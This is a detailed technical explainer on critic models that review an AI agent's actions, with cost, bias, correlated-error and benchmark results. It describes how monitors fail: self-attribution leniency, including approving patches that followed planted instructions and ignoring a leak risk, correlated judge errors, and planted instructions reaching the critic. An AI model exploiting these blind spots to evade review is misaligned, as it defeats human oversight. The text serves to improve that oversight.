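When a coordinator delegates to worker agents, a worker's report is both the worker's final output and the result of one step in the coordinator's task, so a check on it fits both placements. In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier reviews a sub-agent's work and final report before the main agent receives the report. OpenAI's software has no such check by default. Its input guardrails cover only the first agent in a chain and its output guardrails only the last, so a mistake can pass between agents in the middle unreviewed. OpenAI advises developers who need to check every action to put the check next to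 the tool that performs it.

### What an optional check saves and misses

An optional check costs nothing when the agent doesn't call it. This matters because a critic that reads the whole conversation becomes more expensive as the run gets longer. Suppose each step adds $L$ tokens (the units of text that models process) to the transcript, and the critic rereads everything at each of $n$ steps. In total it reads

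$$L \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens, so a run twice as long costs about four times as much to review. With 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the critic reads about 5 million tokens. If the agent consults it only at steps 5, 50 and 100, it reads 155,000. Storing the part of the transcript that the critic has already processed makes later reviews cheaper, and Anthropic estimates that this pays off from about the third consultation in a conversation.

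The drawback is that an agent asks for help when it recognises a difficulty. The agent that tried to book a seat without checking availability gave no sign of recognising one. Suppose the acting agent asks for review on a share $s$ of the steps it gets wrong, and the critic misses a share $m$ of the errors it reads. An optional check catches $s(1-m)$ of all errors, while a compulsory one catches $1-m$. If $m$ is 25% and the agent asks about only one in five of its errors, the optional check catches 15% of them and the compulsory check 75%. A better critic would barely help here, since even a perfect one would catch only 20%. (All this assumes that the agent is willing to be checked, which is a separate problem for oversight.)

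Anthropic has found that agents tend to ask for advice too rarely, particularly on coding tasks. With Claude Haiku as the acting agent, a short reminder to consult the advisor raised the pass rate by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder had no measurable effect with Sonnet and made Opus slightly worse.

A stricter instruction required the agent to consult the advisor before its first change to any file, even for a one-line edit. It raised Haiku's pass rate by about 7.5 points on an internal coding benchmark but lowered accuracy by about 4 points on a set of 1,266 web-browsing questions. It raised Opus's score by 7 to 10 points on tasks where the model had been consulting the advisor too rarely, but the model then consulted it too often on other tasks, and the overall effect on a mix of tasks was roughly zero. Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own product. The results suggest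 that more checking doesn't always improve performance.

Anthropic calls this instruction a "hard rule", but it is only text in the prompt, so the agent can still fail to follow it. A developer who needs a guarantee would have to enforce the rule in the harness, for example with a hook that blocks the first file change until the history contains a consultation.

A developer can also run a compulsory check without making anyone wait. Anthropic's security plugin for Claude Code does this at three points. It compares each edit with a list of risky patterns, sends the changes to a separate model at the end of each turn, and has an agent examine the surrounding code whenever Claude commits or pushes code. The two model reviews run in the background, and their findings go back to Claude as instructions to fix the code. Anthropic limits the end-of-turn review to 30 changed files and the commit review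 to 20 runs an hour. None of the three checks blocks anything, so a review may find a leaked password only after Claude has pushed it.

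## What the critic sees and what it can check with

A critic has only the text the harness sends it and whatever it can look up with its own tools. In the airline example, that text included the company's policy and the conversation, which together showed that the seat check was missing.

### What each input adds

The critic learns what the agent should achieve from the user's request. If a customer asks to move her flight home from Sunday to Saturday, a critic that can't see her request might notice that the agent's final message contradicts itself, but not that the new flight leaves on the wrong day. Seeing only part of a request can also mislead the critic. If the customer said earlier that she can't fly before noon and the harness forwards only her latest message, the critic will approve a 7 a.m. flight.

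A policy or rubric gives the critic a standard other than its own taste. GitLab, which makes software for developers, advises teams to write acceptance criteria and tests before an agent starts coding, so a reviewer can check the code against them. But written rules are rarely complete, and a critic may apply them too literally. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists literal reading and unstated conventions among possible reasons different judges made the same mistakes, though its data couldn't separate these from other causes.

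The critic also needs the whole proposed output. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had models review solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Because of one provider's rate limit, the reviewers received only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they couldn't inspect the early steps of long solutions.

The history of actions shows what has already happened, such as whether the agent has cancelled the Sunday seat. But it makes the prompt much longer, and models tend to do worse as their input grows. The history can also mislead the critic in the same way it misled the agent. If the agent read a web page with planted instructions, the critic will read them too.

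The agent's stated reasoning can reveal a misunderstanding that its action doesn't show. In Alam and colleagues' search experiments, the critic depended on this reasoning to tell whether a search had found what the agent needed. But the reasoning can also persuade the critic that the action is right. If the agent writes that it has confirmed the seat, a critic may accept this without looking for the tool call that would prove it. GitLab warns that a reviewer who shares the author's assumptions tends to miss the same edge cases.

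### Fresh context or full history

Models judge the same work more leniently when it appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model rated actions either in the conversation where it had produced them or in a new conversation, where the user's message contained the action.

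The ratings' AUROC on code patches is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passed its tests gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that failed. It was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated the patch one turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The leniency raised the ratings of bad patches the most. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed planted instructions. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 in its own conversation.

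Telling a model that it had written the action had little effect by itself. The bias came from the layout of the conversation and was strongest when the model really had just generated the action. A developer who tests a critic only on stored examples from other models could therefore miss the bias.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a similar gap by planting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own answer. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared to be the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models could often correct the error but didn't try to without a prompt. Errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected were harder to catch. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these when Tsui presented them as someone else's. Giving a critic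 a fresh context can therefore remove a bias but still leave it without the knowledge it needs to catch an error.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared fresh and same-session reviews on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 was both author and reviewer. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of its findings that were correct:

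| Review | What the reviewer had | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 28.6% |
| Same session | The full history | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the prompt | The original prompt and the work | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The full history and the first review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically reliable. Song had claimed that the fresh session beat all the others, but withdrew the claim after finding that the records of one run couldn't be verified. The fresh session found just 27% of the planted errors, so the choice of context mattered less than the difficulty of the job. Reviewers could also have found most of these errors by reading the work alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults like the skipped seat check, which are visible only in the history.

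A developer can probably get most of both advantages. The harness can start a new conversation and put the record of tool calls and results in the user message, leaving out the agent's reasoning. The critic then sees what happened, but not in the layout that made models lenient in Khullar and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments tested single patches and actions, though, not transcripts of long runs.

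### How independent a second model is

Even with a new role and a fresh session, the same model keeps its knowledge and habits, whereas a different model might know different things. Tanveer compared three reviewers on the same 100 solutions by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which revised a solution once if the reviewer rejected it:

| Reviewer | Final accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
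|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | – | – |
| The same model | 58% | 85% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another family | 64% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model | 52% | 4% | 0% |

Only gpt-oss-20b produced a statistically significant gain over no review, and its lead over the same-model reviewer could be due to chance. The same-model reviewer was too sceptical in this experiment, not too lenient. With only one reviewer of each kind, the experiment can't show whether gpt-oss-20b did better because it came from another model family or because it was better at mathematics.

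Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

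A judge that shares an agent's mistake will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't recognize a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. A weak critic could therefore object to a strong agent's correct work.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses in 400 pairs. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate $p$ and an error correlation of $\rho$, then

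$$P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) = p + \rho(1-p).$$

With $p = 8\%$ and $\rho = 0.56$, this is about 60%. If their errors were independent, it would be 8%.

This probably overstates the problem. When a benchmark's reference answer is wrong, every good judge appears to make the same error. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, that could explain more than half of the overlap. The judges were also all choosing between two responses, whereas an agent and its critic do different jobs and may share fewer or more errors.

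Adding more critics helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues built ten judges from five small open models, with two prompts each, and found an average error correlation of 0.21. They estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

which gives about 3.5 for these ten and 1.4 for the three leading models. The leading models shared few errors with the small ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so a developer who chose one as a critic would gain independence and lose a lot of accuracy.

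### Judges that favour text like their own

A model that gives its own answers high marks may be biased, or its answers may be good. *Play Favorites* (2025) separates the two by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with an independent judge's scores for the same answers, adjusting for one judge being more generous in general. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) made a similar comparison on medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than a panel of other judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias.

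The preference can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that found that judges favour models from their own family even after adjusting for quality. A critic from the same vendor as the acting agent is therefore only partly independent.

These results may be compatible with Tanveer's, where a model rejected a third of its own right answers, because ranking several answers is a different task from looking for a fault in one. A model could rank its own answer above others' and still report a fault in it when prompted to look for errors. Developers can't assume that a critic using the same model as the agent will be too lenient or too harsh, so they have to test it on the task at hand.

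### What models can correct without outside help

A critic that only reads the acting agent's work can give an opinion but no new evidence. Suppose the airline agent tells the customer that her change is free, and the critic objects because such changes usually cost money. The critic may be right, but neither agent has learned anything new about this fare. If the critic looks up the fare rules and finds a $40 fee, it has evidence that the acting agent can check on the same page.

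*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could correct their own answers without outside information. The models answered a question, reviewed the answer and tried again. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed on those problems, but it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The wrong options in those questions often looked plausible, and the request for a review may have pushed the model towards them.

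Earlier studies had reported gains, and Huang and colleagues examined why. In some, including *Reflexion*, the loop used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the school mathematics problems. In a writing test from *Self-Refine*, the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put them in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. They also compared a debate among copies of one model with a majority vote. With nine responses each, the debate reached 83.0% and the vote 88.2%.

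Newer models correct themselves better, but mainly on answers that are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a formula, self-correction raised Haiku's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini's from 97% to 100%. On a multiple-choice reasoning test, Haiku's accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Self-correction turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of the puzzles, but in up to 13.25% of cases on the other question sets. Stav and colleagues didn't compare it with a majority vote using the same amount of compute, so Huang and colleagues' objection still applies. Self-review may also work best where a developer least needs a model as critic, since a few lines of code could check whether a formula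 is satisfied.

Models gain less from revising their own answers on harder, open-ended work. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems from fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities, with up to five turns to improve each answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, lost 0.1. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also found only marginal gains from adding self-correction to DeepSeek-V3, and attributed this to the model already correcting itself while it works out its first answer. None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026.

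Outside feedback has been more dependable than a model's own. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys tests in arithmetic, common sense, planning and code, and the model did better with external or stronger feedback in every comparison it lists. In one comparison, GPT-4 repaired 33.3% of faulty programs with its own feedback and 52.6% with feedback from people.

### CRITIC and the first critics with tools

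Critics that search the web and run code go back to Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *CRITIC*. The same model answers, criticises and revises, as in *Self-Refine*, but it can call tools before it writes the criticism. Write $T$ for the tools, $p$ for a prompt with worked examples, $x$ for the task, $y_t$ for the current answer and $c_t$ for the criticism:

$$c_t = M(p \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t,\; T)$$

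$$y_{t+1} = M(p \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, c_t)$$

For factual questions, the model writes a search query and gets back an excerpt of up to 400 characters from the top page. It compares the excerpt with its answer, searches again if necessary and then revises, for at most three rounds. For mathematics, the model's answer is a program. The tool runs it and returns the result or an error message.

Gou and colleagues also ran the loop without search, so that the model had to write the supposed evidence itself. The scores for ChatGPT, on 500 questions from each of three sets, measure the overlap in words with the reference answer:

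| | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 64.3 | 79.2 | 42.8 |
| Criticism without search | 67.3 | 79.9 | 46.1 |
| Criticism with search | 74.9 | 81.7 | 52.9 |

The average gain was 7.7 points with search and 2.3 without. Search results alone don't explain this, because an agent that could search while working out its first answer scored lower than CRITIC on all three sets.

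The tool mattered less in mathematics. Across three problem sets, ChatGPT gained an average of 7.0 points when it could run its programs and 5.5 when it couldn't. Running a program reveals a crash or an absurd result, but a program that solves the wrong problem can run without producing either.

### A judge with web search and code execution

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tests whether evidence from tools helps a model judge choose the better of two responses. A model first selects the tools that seem useful for the responses. The system runs those tools on each response, then gives the results to a model that chooses between the two. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides without tools.

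The system has three tools. The fact checker splits a response into claims, rewrites each to make sense on its own, and searches the web for support. The code checker runs the proposed program and can write extra tests for it. The mathematics checker uses code to verify calculations. All three depend on a model's judgement, since a model decides whether a search result supports a claim or what a test has shown.

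Existing benchmarks were too easy to show much improvement, so Findeis and colleagues built harder ones. For long factual answers, they had GPT-4o mini write pairs of responses and planted errors in one response in each pair. For programming, they paired correct solutions to 310 competition problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. For mathematics, they took 116 school problems that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly and paired its answers with the correct ones.

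Findeis and colleagues report how often each judge chose the right response. The long prompt in the table, from a widely used judge called ArenaHard, tells the model to write its own answer first:

| Task | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, long prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5 Turbo, short prompt | 31% | 71% |
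| Competition programming | GPT-4o, long prompt | 38% | 72% |

Tools helped most with programming, where judges without them did worse than chance. They tended to prefer GPT-4's faulty code to the correct solutions, possibly because its style was closer to their own. Running the code gave the system evidence other than style.

On factual answers, a better prompt alone raised GPT-4o from 63% to 78%, and adding the tools gained only two more points. Asking a critic to solve the problem before it judges another agent's answer only requires changing the prompt, so a developer should probably try it before building a fact checker.

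On the hard school problems, the tools improved some judges, but none of the versions with tools beat the long prompt without them, and accuracy stayed around 56%. On another set of mathematics problems, the system did beat the long prompt. On easy programming tasks, the judges were already right more than 97% of the time, and tools made them up to 9% worse, perhaps because running the code introduced new errors. On general chat and safety questions, accuracy fell by about 2% at most, largely because the system left 74% of these cases to the ordinary judge.

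Findeis and colleagues also examined 30 of the system's failures by hand. In nine, it had chosen the wrong tool. For example, it checked the facts in a response when it should have preferred the response that refused a dangerous request. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools; a critic can have the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion.

The models in this study are now old, and a judge that compares two finished responses has an easier job than a critic that has only one proposed action to assess. Some evidence is also unavailable before the action. A critic can run a program to see what it does, but it can't book a flight to find out whether the booking was a mistake, unless it has a copy of the environment to inspect.

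### What a useful critique contains

For the customer who wants to fly on Saturday, a useful critique of a bad booking call might look like this:

```json
{
  "fault": "The booking is for the wrong day.",
  "location": "book_flight, field date: 2026-10-18",
  "evidence": "The customer asked for Saturday. 18 October 2026 is a Sunday.",
  "correction": "Check availability for 2026-10-17, then book that date."
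}
```

The critic has to name specific faults. When Lee and colleagues told models which requirements their answers had failed, instead of only asking for an improvement, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points over five turns and reached 98.4%. This result is a best case because the feedback came from the same checklist that graded the answers, and no critic has such a list for a new request. The acting agent also has to be capable enough to use the feedback. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, gained only 28.7 points.

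If the critic gives the location of a mistake, the acting agent doesn't have to find it, which it may not be good at. Tanveer cites earlier work by Tyen and colleagues, in which models struggled to find logical mistakes but reliably corrected them once they were given the location. Without a location, the agent could respond to an objection by rewriting parts of a long patch or plan that were fine.

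If the critic gives evidence for its objection, the acting agent can check the objection before acting on it. For example, if the critic has misread the calendar, the agent can see the mistake from the date the critic cited and keep its original call. If the critic only says "wrong day", the agent has to either trust it or ignore it. A correction from the critic is riskier than an objection because it is a new proposal that nobody has reviewed. The harness should send the revised call through the same check as the first one, even when the critic wrote it.

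## What the running agent does with the verdict

If the critic objects to a booking call, the harness can return the criticism and ask the acting agent for a new call. It can also run nothing, or run a call the critic wrote instead. Alternatively, the acting agent can write several calls from the start and let the critic choose one.

### Feedback, selection, grading and rejection

Ta and colleagues illustrate three mechanisms with the example of a user asking about the weather in New York City. In the feedback mechanism, the acting agent proposes a call with the location "NYC" and the temperature in Celsius. The reviewer objects that the temperature for an American city should be in Fahrenheit, the agent revises the call, and the reviewer approves it.

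With selection, the agent writes five candidate calls and the reviewer picks one. To make the candidates differ, the harness varies the acting model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0.3 to 1.0. Grading works the same way, except that the reviewer scores each candidate from 0 to 1 and gives a reason, and the harness takes the highest-scoring one. In the example, a call with the full city name and Fahrenheit scores 0.9, and one that abbreviates the unit to "C" scores 0.3.

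Selection and grading take a single review, and the acting agent never has to interpret any criticism. But the critic can only choose among the calls it receives. If the airline agent has overlooked the rule about checking seats, all five candidates will probably be `book_flight`, and the critic will have to pick a bad call. With grading, the harness could refuse to run any candidate below a minimum score. In Ta and colleagues' version, the candidate with the highest score always wins, however low that score is. A developer who wanted a minimum would first have to check how often calls that the model scores at 0.7, for example, are correct.

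A rejection stops the call and lets the acting agent decide what to do next. The main difference from feedback is that the agent doesn't have to improve the same step and may instead try something else or give up. A rejection can come without a reason, in which case the agent has to guess what was wrong.

In *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer could approve a proposed call, replace it with its own, or suggest a question for the customer. Replacing the call avoids a second round and works even if the acting agent is too weak to act on criticism. But nothing checks the reviewer's call before it runs.

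### When to stop asking for revisions

Feedback needs a stopping rule, because the two agents may never agree. The loop looks like this:

```
history = conversation so far
repeat up to N times:
    proposal = acting_model(history)
    verdict = critic(history, proposal)
    if not verdict.error:
        return run(proposal)
    history = history + [proposal, verdict.message]
return limit_reached(history)
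```

The loop ends when the critic approves a proposal or has rejected N of them. Ta and colleagues set N to five with GPT-4o as the reviewer and to two with GPT-5 mini. They don't specify what their harness does after the Nth rejection, which is the `limit_reached` step above.

If the critic still rejects the latest proposal, what the harness should do depends on the harm the call could cause. For a search, it can run the proposal anyway, much as Critic-R keeps its last set of documents even if the critic still rejects them. For a call that spends money, deletes something or sends a message, it should run nothing and pass the case to a person, with the proposal and the objection. If nobody is available, the agent can tell the customer that it couldn't complete the request. Running the last proposal by default would be a poor choice for these calls, because the check would then let them through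 in exactly the cases where the two models disagree most.

A high limit has a cost besides time. Suppose the acting agent can't fix its error and the critic misses a share $m$ of the faulty calls it reads. If the misses are independent, the chance that a faulty call gets through within $N$ rounds is

$$1 - (1-m)^N.$$

With $m = 25\%$, this probability is 25% after one round, 44% after two and 76% after five. A critic that has caught an error once will probably catch it again, so the real increase should be smaller, unless the agent's revisions start to satisfy the critic without fixing the error.

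A harness can also stop early when further rounds look pointless. In one method tested in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), a model revises its own plan until the plan stops changing. A limit per step may not be enough in a long conversation, since five rounds at each of 40 steps allow 200 reviews. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tests a system that can reset an agent's conversation when it has gone astray. To prevent infinite loops, the system allows only three resets in the whole conversation.

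### Apple's results on single tool calls

Ta and colleagues tested these mechanisms with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the acting agent throughout. The reviewers were GPT-4o and two small OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini.

Their first benchmark was the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, in which the agent receives one request and a list of tools. In four categories, which together form the relevance suite, the right response is one or more tool calls. In the irrelevance category, none of the tools fits the request, and the agent should recognise this. The table gives scores on the curated part of the benchmark. The short prompt only asks the reviewer to judge whether the response is correct in context, and the longer one lists criteria that Ta and colleagues wrote by hand:

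| Mechanism | Reviewer | Reviewer's prompt | Relevance suite | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| Feedback | GPT-4o | Short | 91.4% | 89.6% |
| Selection | GPT-4o | Short | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Grading | GPT-4o | Short | 91.3% | 85.8% |
| Feedback | GPT-4o | Longer, by hand | 91.5% | 84.6% |
| Feedback | GPT-5 mini | Longer, by hand | 91.0% | 87.6% |
| Feedback | GPT-5 mini | Revised automatically | 92.5% | 90.4% |

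In the best result, irrelevance detection rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. GPT-4o with a prompt of only a few lines achieved most of that gain, reaching 89.6% when it reviewed calls by the same model. When a request did need a tool, reviewers added at most 1.6 points.

With the short prompt, feedback was much better than selection or grading at spotting requests that no tool could serve. This makes sense if all five candidates contain a tool call, because a selector then can't choose one without a call. But with the longer prompt, the same GPT-4o reviewer scored 84.6%, slightly below the score with no reviewer.

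That comparison is less reliable than it looks. In a separate experiment, Ta and colleagues report 90.4% for GPT-4o with the longer prompt on the same category. The study doesn't state how many rounds the second experiment allowed, so the number may have differed between the two. Either way, the two results for the same reviewer and prompt differ by 5.8 points, which is more than the best gain in the table, so small differences between rows are weak evidence.

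In the separate experiment, with the longer prompt, the o3-mini reviewer corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and spoiled 11.7% of its correct responses, compared with 34.9% and 12.9% for GPT-4o. Whether a reviewer with such rates helps overall depends on how often the agent is right without it.

BFCL also has a "live" part made up of user-contributed requests, which are generally harder. On this part, the best reviewer from the table raised irrelevance detection from 77.6% to 83.6%, but the score on the relevance suite fell from 79.2% to 78.5%. The reviewer had become better at stopping calls the agent shouldn't make, but it didn't improve the calls the agent should make.

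### Revising the reviewer's prompt

The GPT-4o reviewer was over-sceptical, and telling it not to expect results from calls that hadn't run yet cut the redundant rounds from 23% to 8% of cases. That instruction alone didn't improve the agent's tool calls. With GPT-5 mini, the agent scored 90.5% on the relevance suite when the reviewer had the short prompt plus this instruction, slightly less than the agent scored alone. The longer prompt therefore added more advice against excessive criticism. It told the reviewer not to be pedantic, to accept sensible defaults, to rely only on the conversation and the tool documentation, and to remember that some requests have no solution.

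Ta and colleagues then automated the revision with a method called GEPA. It starts from a hand-written prompt and collects cases the reviewer misjudged. A reasoning model reads these cases and proposes changes to the prompt, and the process repeats until it converges. Only the reviewer's prompt changes, so the acting agent needs no adjustment.

The resulting prompt was about four and a half times as long, at 1,599 tokens instead of 358. With GPT-5 mini as the reviewer, it raised the score on the relevance suite by 1.5 points and on irrelevance detection by 2.8. Its rules include preferring the fewest calls that produce the requested output, treating thresholds as inclusive, and expecting 3% to appear as 0.03 unless the documentation specifies otherwise.

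Rules like these may partly describe how BFCL scores answers. Results on the live requests give this some support. There, the revised prompt still improved irrelevance detection by 2.8 points over the handwritten one, but the relevance score fell by 0.4. A developer who revises a critic's prompt this way should set aside some labelled cases to test whether the new rules apply beyond the cases that produced them.

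### Apple's results on long conversations

The second benchmark, τ²-Bench, simulates customer-service conversations in three domains. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy while it looks up and changes records. In the airline and retail domains, the scorer checks the final state of the company's database and whether the agent told the customer what she needed to know. The telecom domain includes troubleshooting. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, explains that customers in τ²-Bench can have their own tools, so the agent has to guide them through steps it can't carry out itself.

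GPT-4o was both the acting agent and the reviewer in all of these tests. The scores are averages over three runs:

| Mechanism | Reviewer's prompt | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.0% | 62.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% |
| Feedback | Short | 40.7% | 62.6% | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Feedback | Tailored | 40.7% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 52.9% |
| Selection | Short | 42.7% | 61.1% | 38.0% | 47.3% |
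| Selection | Tailored | 48.0% | 61.4% | 48.2% | 52.5% |
| Grading | Short | 47.3% | 60.5% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Grading | Tailored | 46.7% | 65.8% | 48.8% | 53.8% |

The best average, 55.8%, is 7.1 points above the score without a reviewer, and the whole gain comes from telecom. Telecom's rise from 41.2% to 64.0% raised the average by 7.6 points, and small drops in airline and retail lowered it by about half a point. Those drops could easily be chance, but nothing in these results supports adding a feedback loop to an airline agent. Grading with the tailored prompt looks better for an airline agent, since it improved both airline and retail.

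Under the tailored prompt, the reviewer had to check that the agent had followed the policy and verified any preconditions, and was not to treat a partial step as an error. This prompt helped selection and grading but lowered the average for feedback by 2.9 points, possibly because a list of things to check gives a reviewer more grounds to object. Extra objections do little damage when the reviewer only ranks candidates, but in a feedback loop every unfounded objection forces a revision.

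Ta and colleagues don't explain why telecom gained so much. Troubleshooting has many steps in a fixed order, so a second reader may have been more likely to notice a skipped step. Mistakes in the benchmark may also have hidden gains elsewhere. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which used τ²-Bench to test a training method, mentions that a later release fixed more than 75 airline and retail tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example of such a mistake. A customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what her other flights will cost. The agent correctly answers $708, but the scorer fails it for not saying $1,628, a total that includes the cancelled flights.

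The reviewer also changed the kind of mistake that agents made. Ta and colleagues sorted the failed conversations by type of error, with and without a reviewer. Because fewer conversations failed with the reviewer, the shares of failures alone are a little misleading. The last two columns multiply them by the overall failure rates of 51.3% and 44.2%, on the assumption that the breakdown refers to the best setup:

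| Error | Share of failures, no reviewer | Share of failures, reviewer | Share of all conversations, no reviewer | Share of all conversations, reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the policy | 31% | 18% | 16% | 8% |
| Ignored context | 24% | 15% | 12% | 7% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 19% | 22% | 10% | 10% |
| Gave wrong inputs | 16% | 18% | 8% | 8% |
| Said too much | 10% | 27% | 5% | 12% |

Failures from broken policies and ignored context fell by roughly half. Failures from wrong tools and wrong inputs stayed about the same in number but made up a larger share of the total. The reviewer seems to have been good at noticing what the agent had forgotten but no help with the details of a tool call. More than twice as many conversations failed because the agent said too much. Ta and colleagues connect this increase to the over-sceptical reviewer, which again objected to tool calls without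 an explanation.

An agent can benefit from feedback only if it can recognise a bad objection, and newer models still have trouble with bad advice. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had the simulated customers in τ²-Bench add a plausible but wrong suggestion to their requests. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 89.2% to 79.2%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 85.6% to 53.8%, even though the customers had instructions to give way if the agent disagreed. Wu and colleagues didn't test advice from critics, which might be even harder to resist when it arrives as a system message, as it did in Apple's study.

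Without a reviewer or any misleading suggestions, the five models they tested scored between 85.6% and 91.4% on τ²-Bench. In Apple's tests, GPT-4o with its best reviewer scored about 30 points lower, though the benchmark versions and test conditions may differ. Replacing the acting agent would have helped far more than adding a critic. A reviewer for one of the newer agents would have far fewer errors to correct and many more correct calls that it could spoil.

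### How much time the reviews took

On BFCL, feedback from GPT-4o raised the average time per request from 1.27 to 7.87 seconds, a factor of 6.2. The slowest 5% of requests took more than 22 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds without a reviewer. On τ²-Bench, the average conversation lengthened from 158.7 to 384.3 seconds, a factor of 2.4.

Ta and colleagues consider the delay more acceptable in long conversations because it is spread over many turns. But a customer waits nearly as long for each check on τ²-Bench as on BFCL. A τ²-Bench conversation had about 40 turns and the reviewer ran almost once per turn, so the extra 226 seconds come to between five and six seconds per turn, compared with 6.6 seconds per request on BFCL. The ratio is lower on τ²-Bench mostly because each turn was slower to begin with.

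Ta and colleagues suggest that applications handling many short requests go without a reviewer or use one only in uncertain cases. They also propose training a smaller, faster model to imitate the reviewer, but haven't tested this idea.

### A critic that could only approve or reject

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested a critic on planning tasks, such as moving packages between cities or finding beds for hospital patients. The agent receives the task in plain language, while a hidden formal model determines whether each action is allowed in the current situation. For example, a bed in the simulated hospital becomes dirty when a patient leaves, and the agent has to account for this before using the bed again. A single disallowed action ends the run, because it might be unsafe in a real hospital.

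The critic was a separate call to the same model as the acting agent. It read the same history, had no tools, and approved or rejected every action before it ran. After a rejection, the acting agent received the reason and could propose another action. There was no limit on rejections per step, but each run had a budget of at least 20 calls, and every proposal used one, approved or not.

The models were already old when the study appeared, and none had training in long reasoning. They solved the following shares of the 40 solvable tasks:

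| Model | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.5% | 0.0% |

The critic didn't improve the result for any model. With 40 tasks, only a gap of more than 20 points would have been statistically reliable, and none of the differences was that large.

Without the critic, 67% of runs ended with a forbidden action, and with it 66% did, so the critic did almost nothing to prevent the actions it was meant to stop. The share of runs that exhausted their budget rose from 0.6% to 15.0%, and the average run used 1.8 times as many tokens. The critic's rejections wasted many calls, but apparently it was rejecting the wrong proposals.

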